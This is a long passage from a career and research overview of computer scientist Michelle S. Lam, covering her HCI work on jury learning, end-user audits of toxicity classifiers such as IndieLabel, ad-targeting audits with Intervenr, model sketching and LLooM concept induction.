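# Michelle S. Lam: career and research in human-computer interaction

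## Stanford training and first research, 2016 to 2021

Michelle S. Lam is a computer scientist who studied at Stanford University and did her doctoral research in its Human-Computer Interaction Group. She builds tools that let people with no training in artificial intelligence influence how AI systems learn, find out where those systems fail, and give them direction. One question joins the work: who gets to decide how an AI system behaves? Usually it is the engineers who build the system and the company that owns it. Lam (2022), in *End-User Auditing and Model Sketching*, the abstract of a talk at Stanford, argued that technical repairs may not rescue tools that were wrong from the start, and called for "a shift in voice and power in technology design". (The Brown Institute's *Monica Lam* profiles a different person, a Stanford professor known for work on compilers and virtual assistants.)

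Her field, human-computer interaction (HCI), is the study and design of how people use computing systems. HCI researchers publish mainly at conferences. *Michael Bernstein*, a profile from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists CHI, CSCW and UIST among the top ones. CHI covers the whole field, while CSCW focuses on how groups work and communicate through computers, and UIST focuses on new interfaces and the software behind them.

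### Student research, 2016 to 2019

Lam earned a BS and an MS in computer science at Stanford, concentrating on HCI and AI, according to the Brown Institute's *Michelle Lam*. Her first paper, *Atelier* (Suzuki, Salehi and colleagues, 2016), appeared while she was an undergraduate. She was the third of five authors, and the last was Michael Bernstein, a Stanford professor who designs social and interactive technologies. *Atelier* reports a survey of 96 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for jobs such as programming and design. Of these freelancers, 94% wanted to broaden their skills, but 39% felt they could not learn a new one within six months, most often because studying would take time away from paid work.

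The team proposed the "micro-internship", in which a beginner does a real, paid job from the marketplace under an experienced freelancer. The freelancer breaks the job into milestones, holds office hours and checks the result before the client sees it. By default, the two split the fee equally. The team estimated from a sample of 120 postings that about a quarter of Upwork's jobs would suit micro-internships.

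For the experiment, they hired 22 beginners to build an online store for $300 and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of five mentors. Fifteen finished, but the team threw out one entry because the intern had quietly recruited friends. An outside expert, who did not know which interns had mentors, gave the eight mentored projects a median score of 6.0 out of 10 and the other six 5.5, a difference well within chance. Mentored interns who devoted a larger share of their messages to questions did better work (a correlation of 0.84), but they chose how much to ask, and the abler ones may have asked more. Mentored interns were also poorly paid. They took 40.8 hours on average, so their half of the $300 came to less than $4 an hour, when beginners often charged $10. The chat messages and the interns' own accounts provide better evidence for Atelier. One intern recalled that his mentor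 spotted in a few minutes a mistake he had spent hours looking for.

In 2018 Lam turned to machine learning itself, working on a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories. Developers train a classifier on many examples, each labeled with the right answer. These labels are its only source of information about which answers are right. In each round of training, the model predicts labels, and the training procedure measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. The developers then test the model on examples that were not used in training.

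In *Power Networks* (2018), Lam, Catherina Xu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from emails which of two employees outranked the other. The work began as a project in a Stanford course on language processing, and Lam and Xu contributed equally. The emails came from Enron, the failed energy company, and the labels came from a record of its hierarchy. The team masked greetings and signatures so that the model could not rely on the roles of particular employees. They then passed each email through a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words, to produce a summary. A second network, an LSTM, processed the summaries of each person's emails in the order the emails were sent. The final step combined the results for both people with simple facts, such as how many recipients each usually wrote to, to predict who ranked higher.

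Within single email threads, this model was right 80.4% of the time, against 73.0% for the best earlier method. The paper's abstract reports this gain of 7.4 percentage points as 10.1%, a relative figure. Most of the gain came from using a neural network at all, since a version that lumped each person's emails together already reached 78.7%. When the team pooled all the emails between two people, a version that ignored their order scored best, at 83.0%, against 70.0% for the older kind of method. The model mistook a subordinate's "Don't use the ftp site while I am away" for a superior's message, and a boss's courteous holiday note for a subordinate's. All the emails came from one company, so the results don't show how well the method would work elsewhere.

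That same summer Lam finished her undergraduate thesis and, with eleven co-authors, wrote *Amanuensis* (2018), an overview of ideas from a Stanford course about software that assists programmers. Her thesis, *Eevee* (Lam, 2018), described a photo editor for people who know what they want a picture to convey but not which operations would achieve it. The user gives a high-level goal, and the system translates it into a series of small edits, using computer vision to identify the objects in the image and their outlines, attributes and relations. She limited the project to the humorous edits of internet memes. Bernstein was the primary adviser, and Ranjay Krishna, one of his doctoral students, was the second. A short version appeared at CHI 2019 as an extended abstract, with Lam as first author. Eevee does not address fairness or public influence, but her later tools divide the work in the same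 way, with the person working with ideas and the software handling the technical steps.

In September 2018, the Siebel Scholars program named Lam one of five Stanford computer science students in its class of 2019. The award provided $35,000 for her final year of study (Siebel Scholars, 2018).

### Fairness at Facebook

Lam's next paper dealt with labels that people can get wrong. Enron's hierarchy showed who outranked whom, but few such records exist for the judgments that social media companies make about speech. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) described how a team at a large technology company checks whether its systems treat groups of users fairly. All sixteen authors, including Lam, are listed under Facebook's name, so she very probably worked there in some capacity. The time between her master's year and her doctorate leaves room for a job, but the paper gives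 neither her position nor her share of the work.

The paper separates three levels of fairness. At the product level, the company asks whether the product's goals are fair, at the policy level whether its rules are fair, and at the implementation level whether people and models apply those rules evenly. The mathematics applies to implementation. Suppose a model estimates the probability *p* that a post is bullying. Removing a harmless post is a false positive, and leaving up a bullying one is a false negative. If a false negative is *c* times as bad as a false positive, removing the post has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, and leaving it up has an expected harm of *c* × *p*. These are equal when *p* = 1/(1 + *c*), so the platform should remove posts above that threshold. The threshold is 20% if a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, and 91% if a false positive is ten times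 as bad as a false negative.

That formula does not include how common bullying is in a group. Bakalar and colleagues conclude that if an error is equally harmful whichever group it affects, the same threshold should apply to all groups. They object to the popular alternative of equalizing error rates because those rates depend on easy cases. A group that posts "Happy birthday!" more often will have a lower false positive rate, however the system handles its doubtful posts. Bad actors could also exploit the rule by flooding the platform with obvious harassment. The system would catch these posts, which would lower the group's rate of misses and require the system to be more lenient with the group's other posts.

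Human labelers are harder to check than models, because nobody can read off the threshold in a person's head. The authors borrow signal detection theory from psychology, which assumes that a labeler senses some strength of evidence in each post and reports a violation when it passes a personal cut-off *t*. The evidence follows one bell curve for harmless posts and another for violating ones, a distance *d* apart. The labeler's false positive and false negative rates are enough to work out *t* and *d*. With the share of posts that are violations, *φ*, they give the cost ratio implied by the labeler's decisions:

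*c* = ((1 − *φ*)/*φ*) × exp(−*td* + *d*²/2)

A labeler can have the same error rates for two groups and still weigh its mistakes differently between them. Suppose, hypothetically, that it wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts and misses 20% of bullying ones in both group A and group B. If 10% of A's posts and 20% of B's are bullying, the formula gives a cost ratio of about 5.6 for A and 2.5 for B. The labeler is implicitly treating missed bullying from B as less than half as important as missed bullying from A.

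The paper works through hypothetical cases and publishes no measurements from Facebook's products, so outsiders cannot tell from it how fair the company's labelers or models were. The team also concedes that the method cannot distinguish a labeler who is careless about one group's posts from a labeler whose task is harder. Every error rate in the paper depends on a correct answer, known as the ground truth label, which the team took from an expert in applying the written policy for a subset of posts. This is a sensible way to find out whether labelers follow the policy, but it does not show whether the people who live under the policy would have set the same limits. The paper assigns that question to the product and policy levels, with advice from specialists and from people who have experienced the harm.

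### What a majority vote discards

Developers usually hire annotators, rather than experts, to label the examples a model learns from, and they collect several opinions on each example. They commonly use these labels to train toxicity classifiers, models that score how abusive or harmful a comment is. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), publishers such as *The New York Times* and *El País* use one such classifier, Perspective API, to flag comments for a human moderator, label them as toxic or reject them automatically.

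In a hypothetical example, a woman posts a video of an engine she has rebuilt, and a stranger comments, "Brave of you to drive that thing, sweetheart." Five annotators rate the comment from 1 (not at all toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic), and the developer counts 3 or more as toxic. Three annotators read it as friendly teasing and rate it 1, 1 and 2. The other two, women who work in garages and have heard the line before, rate it 4 and 5. The comment counts as not toxic under both a majority vote and the average rating of 2.6.

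The classifier receives the label "not toxic", just as it would if all five annotators had found the comment harmless. The label doesn't show that two of them objected, or that the two had something in common. If the developer had hired one more mechanic in place of one of the others, the label could have flipped, so whoever recruits the annotators partly decides which comments the model will classify as toxic. Voting works well when annotators disagree because of slips, as when one tired annotator in five mistakes a cat for a dog, but badly when they all read carefully and differ in what they find acceptable.

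The same difficulty arises with the systems in Lam's later research. A large language model (LLM) produces and classifies language after training on large amounts of text, typically by learning to predict the next word. Prediction alone does not make its answers honest or useful, so developers train it further on people's judgments of its answers and on written rules. Alignment is the effort to make such a system behave as people intend and in keeping with their values, which raises the question of whose intentions and values count. If three raters out of five prefer one answer and the training data include only the majority's choice, the other two raters' views are lost. Written rules also leave gaps. Lam pointed out in 2025 on *Michelle Lam*, her profile on the social network Bluesky, that an instruction to be helpful and polite does not settle whether a chatbot should volunteer financial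 advice when somebody mentions stocks.

### Doctoral study and the first audit project

Lam probably began her PhD in the autumn of 2020. Stanford News' *The Brown Institute of Stanford and Columbia universities announces its Magic Grant* (2021) called her a doctoral candidate that June, and the Brown Institute's biography, evidently from about the same time, has her in her first year. Neither names an adviser. Bernstein and James Landay, another Stanford computer science professor, are both co-authors of four papers that she led between 2022 and 2026, according to the dblp bibliography's list for *Michelle S. Lam*. She was also a Technology and Racial Equity Graduate Fellow for 2021–22, according to *Michelle Lam*, from Stanford's Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity (CCSRE).

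Lam's first large doctoral project was In(advert)ent, a study of race and gender bias in online advertising. The Brown Institute for Media Innovation, run jointly by Stanford's engineering school and Columbia Journalism School, funded it with one of its nine Magic Grants for 2021–22. Lam shared the grant with Landay, the communication professor Jeff Hancock and Danaë Metaxa, then a postdoctoral researcher.

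The plan was a form of algorithm audit, in which investigators query a system repeatedly and study its outputs to learn how it behaves and whom it affects. In the best-known case, the news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, was racially biased. Simple probes can reveal a lot. Bakalar and colleagues recount that researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit, noticed that their toxicity classifier marked innocuous comments as toxic if they contained words such as "gay" or "muslim". The researchers added neutral sentences with those words to the training data, and the classifier improved.

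Advertising is hard to probe from outside in that way because each person sees different ads and many separate companies deliver them. The In(advert)ent team therefore proposed to follow real users across the web and measure how the ads they saw differed by race and gender. The team also planned to change the ads and observe any effect on users' behavior and beliefs. Lam and Metaxa published on targeted advertising in 2023.

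In both the Jigsaw case and the advertising plan, researchers chose what to look for. Lam came to see this as a limit on audits in general. She told Stanford HAI in 2022 that experts cannot practically audit on behalf of everyone whom algorithms harm, and that they are often aware of only a narrow range of possible harms. By then she had worked on two responses to this problem. Jury learning, a project led by Mitchell Gordon, keeps annotators' disagreements in the model, and end-user audits are led by ordinary users.

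## Jury learning and end-user audits, 2022

Both projects led to papers in 2022, with Hancock and Bernstein among the co-authors, and both relied on datasets that keep each annotator's ratings separate. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lets developers choose whose judgments a classifier should imitate. Gordon was another Stanford graduate student. The paper won a Best Paper award at CHI 2022, according to the Stanford HCI Group's publication list.

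### How a jury reaches a verdict

Suppose the woman with the rebuilt engine posted her video on a car forum whose owner wants women to have half the say over which comments count as toxic. Jury learning can do this with an existing dataset if it records who gave each rating and which groups that person belongs to. With ordinary labels, the owner would have to recruit new annotators and build a new dataset. The owner fills 12 seats, the usual size of an American jury, with six women and six men. A seat can also be reserved for a narrower group, such as Black women, or for one particular annotator.

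When a new comment arrives, a model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate it. The system then draws 12 annotators at random who fit the seats and averages their predicted ratings. A single draw might pick unusual people, so the system repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages as the verdict. It also shows how the juries split, so if 85 find the comment toxic and 15 do not, the owner can see that the verdict depended partly on which annotators were drawn.

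Each juror's vote is a model's prediction, made without the juror seeing the comment. The team's method comes from recommender systems, the software that predicts how a viewer will rate a film. A film usually has ratings from other viewers, but nobody has rated a new comment, so the model has to work from the text. BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The model also learns an embedding for each group and each annotator. The group embeddings draw on everyone in a group, which helps when one person has rated few comments, while the annotator embeddings capture how each person differs from the rest. Another network combines all of these into a predicted rating. It could learn, for instance, that religious annotators react more strongly to comments about religion.

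The owner may also want to know how different the jury would have to be to reverse a verdict. The authors call the answer a counterfactual jury. If group *k* holds *p*ₖ of the 12 seats and its members' average predicted rating is *s*ₖ, the jury's average is

*v* = (Σ *p*ₖ*s*ₖ) / 12

and the comment counts as toxic if *v* is above 1, on a scale from 0 to 4. The software searches for a new allocation *p*\* that still fills 12 seats, puts *v* on the other side of the threshold and makes Σ(*p*ₖ − *p*\*ₖ)² as small as possible.

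If men would rate a comment 0.8 on average and women 1.4, a jury of eight men and four women gives an average of (8 × 0.8 + 4 × 1.4)/12 = 1.0. The comment is not toxic, because the average is not above 1. With seven men and five women, the average is 1.05 and the comment is toxic. Changing one seat reverses the verdict, which shows the owner that the choice of jury decided the case. The choice of threshold also decided it. Elsewhere in the paper, the team counts an average of exactly 1 as toxic, and under that rule the first jury would have found the comment toxic.

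A developer can also change the jury's makeup according to a tweet's subject. In one example, six seats stay fixed and the other six go to women when the tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors when it contains "#blm".

### Testing the predictions

The team trained and tested the model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues collected the ratings in a survey of 17,280 people, described in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. If a rating of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic, annotators of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time. Kumar and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic, so carelessness cannot explain all of the disagreement.

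For comparison, Gordon's team trained a standard classifier that makes one prediction per comment, regardless of who is judging it. They tested both models on comments excluded from training, using mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual ratings.

| Ratings to predict | MAE, standard classifier | MAE, jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual annotators | 0.90 | 0.61 |
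| Black annotators only | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Asian annotators only | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Average of a ten-person panel | 0.41 | 0.27 |

"Jury Learning" acknowledges that the improvement for individuals is not very surprising, since only its model receives information about who is rating. The standard classifier's much larger error for Black annotators is more informative, because it shows that a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings fits some people's judgments considerably worse than others'. Jury learning nearly closed that gap.

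The team also tested a version that was given each annotator's groups but not their identity. Its error was 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement came from including the individual annotator. This is awkward for a method whose users will mostly fill jury seats by gender, race or politics, because those categories help predict how a person will rate a comment, but less than the person's own past ratings do.

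No comment in the dataset had ratings from 12 people, so the team tested verdicts on 550 panels of ten. The average error was 0.27, which is low but could still put a comment near the threshold on the wrong side. The panels also consisted of whoever had rated a comment, rather than deliberately designed juries.

### The moderators' juries

To see what juries people would design, the researchers recruited 18 volunteer moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, and paid each $40 to complete a survey. Each moderator read sample comments from a hypothetical platform and filled 12 jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The team analyzed only 16 of the juries because two moderators had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone".

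The original dataset's annotators were 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The second figure is large mainly because the dataset had very few non-binary annotators. Thirteen moderators said they had aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten had prioritized the groups that the sample comments attacked.

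When the team ran these juries through the model, an average of 13.6% of decisions differed from the standard classifier's. Annotators disagreed more often about the comments whose labels changed (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%).

No online community used the juries, although the paper's abstract calls this a field evaluation. The 13.6% figure doesn't show whether the changed decisions were better, or whether the people on any platform would have preferred them. The comparison also changes both the people on the jury and the model that makes the predictions, so some labels might have changed even with a jury that matched the original annotators. The researchers could have separated the two effects by running such a jury through their own model.

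### Who fills the seats

The method does not ensure that a jury is fair. "Jury Learning" states plainly that a developer who seats racist jurors, on purpose or by accident, will get a racist classifier. Lam and her coauthors argue that every classifier reproduces some people's judgments, and that choosing those people openly is often better than inheriting them from a large and somewhat random dataset. They want organizations to publish the composition of their juries, along with a version of the tool that anyone can try, so that outsiders can object to the choice much as lawyers can object when the other side removes a juror. This would help only where an organization agrees to publish.

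A second danger is that developers will treat a group as if all its members thought alike. For this reason, the authors model individuals, and the interface shows where each juror falls within the group. They concede that the problem remains, because the system still has to reduce 100 juries to a single verdict.

"Jury Learning" offers less of a solution for privacy. A diverse jury may require facts such as an annotator's sexual orientation, and an attacker could combine a leaked dataset with other records to identify people. The paper suggests warning annotators of this risk and investigating differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit what anyone can learn about one person from a dataset, but it describes the conflict between diverse juries and privacy as an open question.

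A platform could blame its jury for an unpopular decision instead of defending a policy of its own. *Jury Learning* responds that the organization remains responsible for what its classifier does, but the software does nothing to enforce this. In the paper's example, the founder of a social network invites members of her community to agree on a jury together, but the tool would work just as well if she chose alone. A court does not let one person pick the jury, and real jurors talk to each other before they vote. Jury learning lacks both protections. It makes the jury's makeup visible and easy to change, but whoever runs the system still decides who is on it.

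### IndieLabel

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) proposed that users without technical training lead audits of entire systems. The main obstacle is the amount of work, since a user would normally have to rate thousands of comments to find where a toxicity classifier differs from her own judgment.

The team's web tool, IndieLabel, cuts this to about 20. The sample covers the whole range of toxicity, with extra comments near the line between toxic and nontoxic. IndieLabel then applies collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's opinions from those of people who have given similar ratings, in this case the annotators whose individual ratings went into the classifier's training data. In about 30 seconds, it builds a personal model that estimates how the user would rate a much larger set of comments.

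The user next picks a topic, or creates one by listing words, and IndieLabel charts where Perspective API agrees or disagrees with her predicted ratings. She reads the comments behind the chart, selects some as evidence and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. The woman with the engine might find that Perspective API gives low scores to many kinds of condescending remarks. She could then report a pattern instead of a single comment. Reading the comments is essential because some apparent disagreements will be errors in IndieLabel's predictions of her ratings.

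Auditors usually treat the system as the standard and ask people what they think of its outputs. Lam told Stanford HAI that her team had reversed this by "taking the user as a point of reference". But an IndieLabel report shows only that Perspective API's outputs differ from one person's judgments, so a developer still has to decide whether that person is right.

Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. Working independently, they found problems that expert audits of Perspective API had already documented, which suggests that the method can detect real faults. They also raised issues that had received little attention. According to Lam and colleagues, the classifier missed veiled forms of hate that perpetuate stigma and too often flagged slurs that marginalized communities have reclaimed. Some participants also found that it over-flagged discussion of sensitive subjects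 such as race and sexual assault. A sample of seventeen is too small to show how common any of these errors is.

The participants did not always agree. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed from their communities altogether. Lam told Stanford HAI that developers need to know about such differences and then "make explicit decisions" about whose position the system should follow. She thought they should do this early and be more deliberate about whom they are designing for. The developer still makes the final decision, as in jury learning, but does not choose the evidence that the audit provides.

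### Who does the work

Lam preferred that platforms invite users from diverse communities to audit an algorithm before its release, so that the reports would go directly to people who could change it. If a company refused, an outside organization could host the audit, but it would have to obtain suitable data and then rely on public pressure. She thought the same approach could work for a social media feed or a system that rates job applicants.

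Lam, Pan and colleagues later released a public version of IndieLabel with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), which collects reports of flaws in AI systems. They announced it in *Anyone Can Audit!*. Anyone could use the tool to audit Perspective API and submit a report to ARVA's AI Vulnerability Database. As an example of what users can contribute, the announcement describes how Twitter users found racial and gender bias in the site's automatic image cropping in 2020. Twitter had apparently tested the feature for such bias before release and found none. However, developers do not have to respond to reports in a public database, as they would under the arrangement Lam preferred.

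Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum make a broader objection in *Community-led AI Audits*. They cite Lam's paper among proposals that shift the burden of auditing onto individual users, who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. They add that such proposals can exclude communities with poor access to digital technology. All three work with the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms alongside community organizations, so they are also defending their own method. In a community-led audit, specialists and the affected community together choose the system, agree on the questions and methods, and plan how to use the results, which may include a lawsuit or a campaign to change policy.

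Their point about technical knowledge is weaker than their point about the burden, since IndieLabel does the technical work and 17 laypeople managed to use it. But a user who finishes an audit has no power over the company and must still persuade it to read the report. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also observe that the people a system harms are sometimes not its users. For example, personnel officers use the software that screens job applications, and rejected applicants never see how it scored anyone else. Auditing such systems, as Lam suggests, would therefore require the employer's cooperation or an organization able to obtain the data, which brings her suggestion close to what Eticas proposes.

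Later researchers have tried to give users more support. Wu and Xian (2024) designed MapMyFeed, a tool for auditing personalized recommendations, partly because many users know little about how the algorithms work. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system in which users investigate image generators, discuss their findings with one another and report them. Forty-five people used it over three weeks to audit Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The researchers then showed the reports to ten industry practitioners and interviewed them about the system's design. The discussion stage fills a gap in IndieLabel, where each person audited alone and the researchers learned only afterward that two users disagreed about a slur. Involving practitioners addresses the other gap, since they would have to act on the reports.

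Perspective API's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which explains that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen as AI has advanced. After that date, users can still document how the classifier behaved, but they can no longer get it corrected. Its judgments will remain in other systems. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counted 29 papers in which researchers used the API to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and 61 in which they used it to evaluate such models. If the API wrongly flagged a reclaimed slur or a frank discussion of sexual assault, such a filter could have removed the text before a language model learned from it.

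## Audits of advertising and models built from concepts, 2023 to early 2024

An end-user audit treats one person's judgment as fixed and measures how far a system departs from it. This works for a toxicity classifier, which is meant to match people's judgments, but less well for advertising, because advertisers try to change what people think and want. An auditor who records only the ads cannot tell whether they had that effect. Lam and Danaë Metaxa, who was by then at the University of Pennsylvania, designed a study of online ads to address this problem, carrying out much of the plan for In(advert)ent.

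### Auditing the users too

*Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) paired an algorithm audit with a user audit, which varies what people see and records how they respond. A sociotechnical audit needs both because auditors must also study "how users change in response", as Lam wrote in *Broadening the Algorithm Auditing Lens to Investigate Targeted Advertising* (2023). The team did not claim to have run the first such audit. Metaxa, for example, had earlier measured gender and racial bias in image search results and then shown people altered results. The method also cannot be used everywhere, since the journalists who audited COMPAS, for instance, could not realistically have given judges different algorithms to see how their rulings changed.

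For the advertising study, the team built Intervenr, a browser extension with a companion website. It recorded the ads on every page that participants opened in Chrome on a computer, and participants could review the ads and delete any they did not want to share. Of the 402 people who set it up, 244 completed the two-week study and earned $30 each.

In the first week, participants saw their usual ads. The researchers then paired them at random, and for a week Intervenr replaced each ad that loaded with one from the partner's collection. The ads were no longer targeted at the person seeing them, but they remained realistic because advertisers had sent each set to a real user. After each week, participants rated how much the ads interested and represented them, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

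People were lukewarm about their own ads, rating them 3.89 for interest and 4.10 for representation, but they rated their partners' ads much lower, at 2.74 and 2.77. Targeting therefore made a clear difference to how people felt about ads. Participants said they recognized 41% of the ads they had seen in the first week, and 21% of ads that Intervenr had not shown them. The 244 participants clicked on only 123 of more than 300,000 ads, too few to show much about whether targeting led to sales.

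More surprisingly, participants rated their interest in their partner's ads 17% higher on average after a week of seeing such ads than in the first survey, when the ads were new to them. Interest in their own ads fell by 1.6%. Lam and colleagues concluded that people had begun to get used to the new ads, and that familiarity may account for much of targeting's apparent success. If so, the industry has a weaker case for collecting so much personal data.

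The evidence for this is suggestive at best. When the team tested all the ratings together, only recognition differed significantly between weeks. That test pooled people's own ads with their partners', so it could have missed a rise in one group of ads, but the rise itself rests on follow-up comparisons. Its reported size, more than a full point on the seven-point scale, is also hard to square with an average interest of 2.93 in individual swapped ads. Everyone received the swap, so no group's ads stayed the same for both weeks. People still rated their own ads higher at the end of the study.

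Testing the privacy argument would also require a comparison with ads placed without any personal data, which the experiment did not include. A partner's ads were still targeted, but at somebody else. The results also gave a reason for caution about abolishing targeting. Interest fell by 1.34 points among women and 0.93 among men, and it fell more among Black participants, who had liked their own ads most, than among White participants. The authors suggest that personalized content may be worth more to people left out of the default content.

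Intervenr did not cover phones, and in a check of 150 pages it caught about 80% of the ads. Lam and her coauthors argued that these gaps probably made them underestimate how quickly people adapt, because participants kept seeing their usual ads elsewhere. Browser extensions like Intervenr let outside auditors work without the advertiser's permission, but they still depend on what the browser maker allows, and the team warned that Google's planned changes to Chrome would restrict them.

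### Sketching a model before building it

In *Model Sketching*, presented at CHI 2023, Lam, Ma and colleagues (2023) turned from auditing finished systems to the first hours of a project, when a developer decides which factors a model should use. They argued that developers rush past this decision to technical choices, such as the type of neural network, and then find it hard to go back. Designers avoid this problem by making quick, rough sketches, and the team wanted an equivalent for machine learning.

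Their sketches consist of concepts, which are attributes named in ordinary language, such as "profanity" or "sarcasm". The developer types a concept's name, and a model already trained on huge amounts of data scores each example without further training. For text, the software uses GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to classify each comment as, for example, "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic". For images, it uses CLIP, which places pictures and words in a shared space of embeddings, and measures how close each picture is to the concept's name. A simple formula, by default a weighted sum, then combines the scores. The software learns the weights from a few dozen examples that the developer has rated.

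Suppose the owner of the car forum chooses the concepts "condescending", "about gender" and "profanity", and the software gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. The stranger's remark to the woman with the engine scores 1, 1 and 0 on these concepts, for a weighted total of 0.7. If the forum removes anything above 0.5, it removes the remark. If the owner had chosen only "profanity", the remark would have scored 0 at any weight and stayed on the forum.

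Seventeen people with machine learning experience tried the tool in hour-long sessions. Each first rated 40 internet memes by whether a social media site should remove them, then had about half an hour to build models that reproduced those ratings. For three quarters of the memes, at least one participant's rating differed from the majority's. On average, participants created 12 concepts and four sketches, and more than half of their ideas for concepts were not on the lists they had written beforehand. One participant moved from profanity to racism, then added Islamophobia after noticing that much of the ethnic hostility in the memes targeted Muslims.

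Some also pointed out that the sample had no homophobic or transphobic memes. When the researchers labeled 170 memes from the full dataset, they found that each kind made up less than 2%. A developer who finds such a gap in half an hour can collect better data before paying for thousands of labels.

Fourteen of the 17 participants were satisfied with the models they built. Before using the tool, participants planned their models in terms of network types and performance measures. Afterward, they wrote about choosing and refining concepts. Lam and colleagues treat this as a shift in thinking, but the participants had just completed a tutorial on concepts and there was no comparison group, so the new vocabulary may not have lasted beyond the session.

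The sketches were less accurate on harder tasks. On film reviews, a sketch judged whether the writer was positive with 91% accuracy, against 93% for a leading model. On the toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, a sketch had a mean absolute error of 1.39 (lower is better), against 0.90 for the published model in the comparison. Jury learning had already reached 0.61 on ratings from that survey. On the original hateful meme task, a sketch would rank a hateful meme above a harmless one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The concepts were also unreliable, as the researchers judged that only about 55% of the texts GPT-3 assigned to the most popular ones belonged there.

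Participants often dropped a good idea when the first word they tried for it failed, and some added narrow concepts just to fix single errors. A weak sketch can therefore mislead a developer about which ideas are worth pursuing. The authors hoped that people without technical training would eventually sketch models too, but everyone in this study was a practitioner.

### Finding concepts in a pile of text

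Model sketching requires someone to think of the right concepts. LLooM, which Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024) presented at CHI 2024 in *Concept Induction*, generates them from the data. Analysts with thousands of posts to read have usually relied on topic models, which group texts that use similar words. Given a set of hostile posts about women, BERTopic, a widely used topic model, returns strings such as "women, power, female", and the analyst has to work out what the posts have in common. LLooM returns "Criticism of traditional gender roles" and a question for deciding whether a post belongs: does it critique or challenge those roles?

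The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Distill.** GPT-3.5 picks out quotations from each text and condenses them into a few short bullet points.
2. **Cluster.** The software pools the bullet points from all the texts, converts them into embeddings and groups similar ones, leaving out those that fit nowhere.
3. **Synthesize.** GPT-4 looks for patterns within each group. For each pattern it writes a name and a test question, and picks one or two typical examples. It does not have to find a label that fits the whole group, which would push it toward vague answers.
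4. **Score.** A language model applies every question to every text, choosing from five answers between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", which the software turns into scores from 1 to 0.
5. **Loop.** Texts that match no concept, or only concepts so broad that they cover at least half the dataset, go through the process again.

The analyst can steer the first and third steps with a phrase such as "social issues", rewrite any question, or add her own concept and see within seconds which texts match. A run on about 200 texts cost $1.44 on average and took 14 minutes.

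BERTopic left 44% of posts related to feminism uncategorized, while LLooM left under 10%. LLooM also identified attitudes that aren't tied to a keyword, such as men's sense of being treated unfairly. But it found only four of BERTopic's eight topics, and those it missed included patriarchy and unequal pay.

A stricter test measured how many of the topics identified by human annotators each method could recover. For summaries of bills in the US Congress, LLooM found 74% and BERTopic 29%, while GPT-4 Turbo found 56% when simply asked for the patterns. For Wikipedia articles, LLooM had no advantage over GPT-4, perhaps because those articles and their labels were in GPT-4's training data. The team then had GPT-4 write new documents on 40 narrow political subjects, such as health insurance. LLooM recovered 71% of the subjects and GPT-4 Turbo 55%, while both found nearly all the broad themes, so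 LLooM's advantage was in finding specific ideas. Its lead over a single prompt may have shrunk since 2024 because language models have improved so much.

Two researchers then used LLooM to revisit data they had already published on. One, who had studied hostility between Democrats and Republicans on Facebook, found 18 of LLooM's 20 concepts helpful, compared with five of BERTopic's eight topics. A concept about party positions led the researcher to notice a previously overlooked pattern of attacks on the other side's stances. The other researcher rated all 16 concepts helpful. Both were experts, but they had written their earlier papers with Bernstein, one of LLooM's authors, so they were not independent evaluators.

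The first researcher also worried that seeing LLooM's categories "might affect my judgement", and Lam and colleagues share the concern. Any biases in the language model can shape the concepts it proposes, and an analyst may not look for what it left out. Results also vary between runs, and the software does not check that quotations are exact or summaries accurate. The main safeguard is that the analyst can trace each concept back to the original texts. Lam later reused concepts of this kind in Policy Maps, a tool for directing language models.

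Concepts can also help repair a trained model. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), a UIST paper led by Yoonho Lee, addresses image classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as identifying a bird by the water behind it. The user compares pictures that the model got right with ones it got wrong and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." CLIP then divides the training images by how well they match the answer, and the software retrains the model to reduce its error on whichever set it classifies less accurately. Twenty-six non-experts spent an average of under three minutes per dataset. Using each person's best description, their corrections raised accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy by an average of 17.1%. Overall accuracy on the bird photographs was lower, at 84% after the average user's correction compared with 96% with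 standard training.

### A social-science scale as a ranking objective

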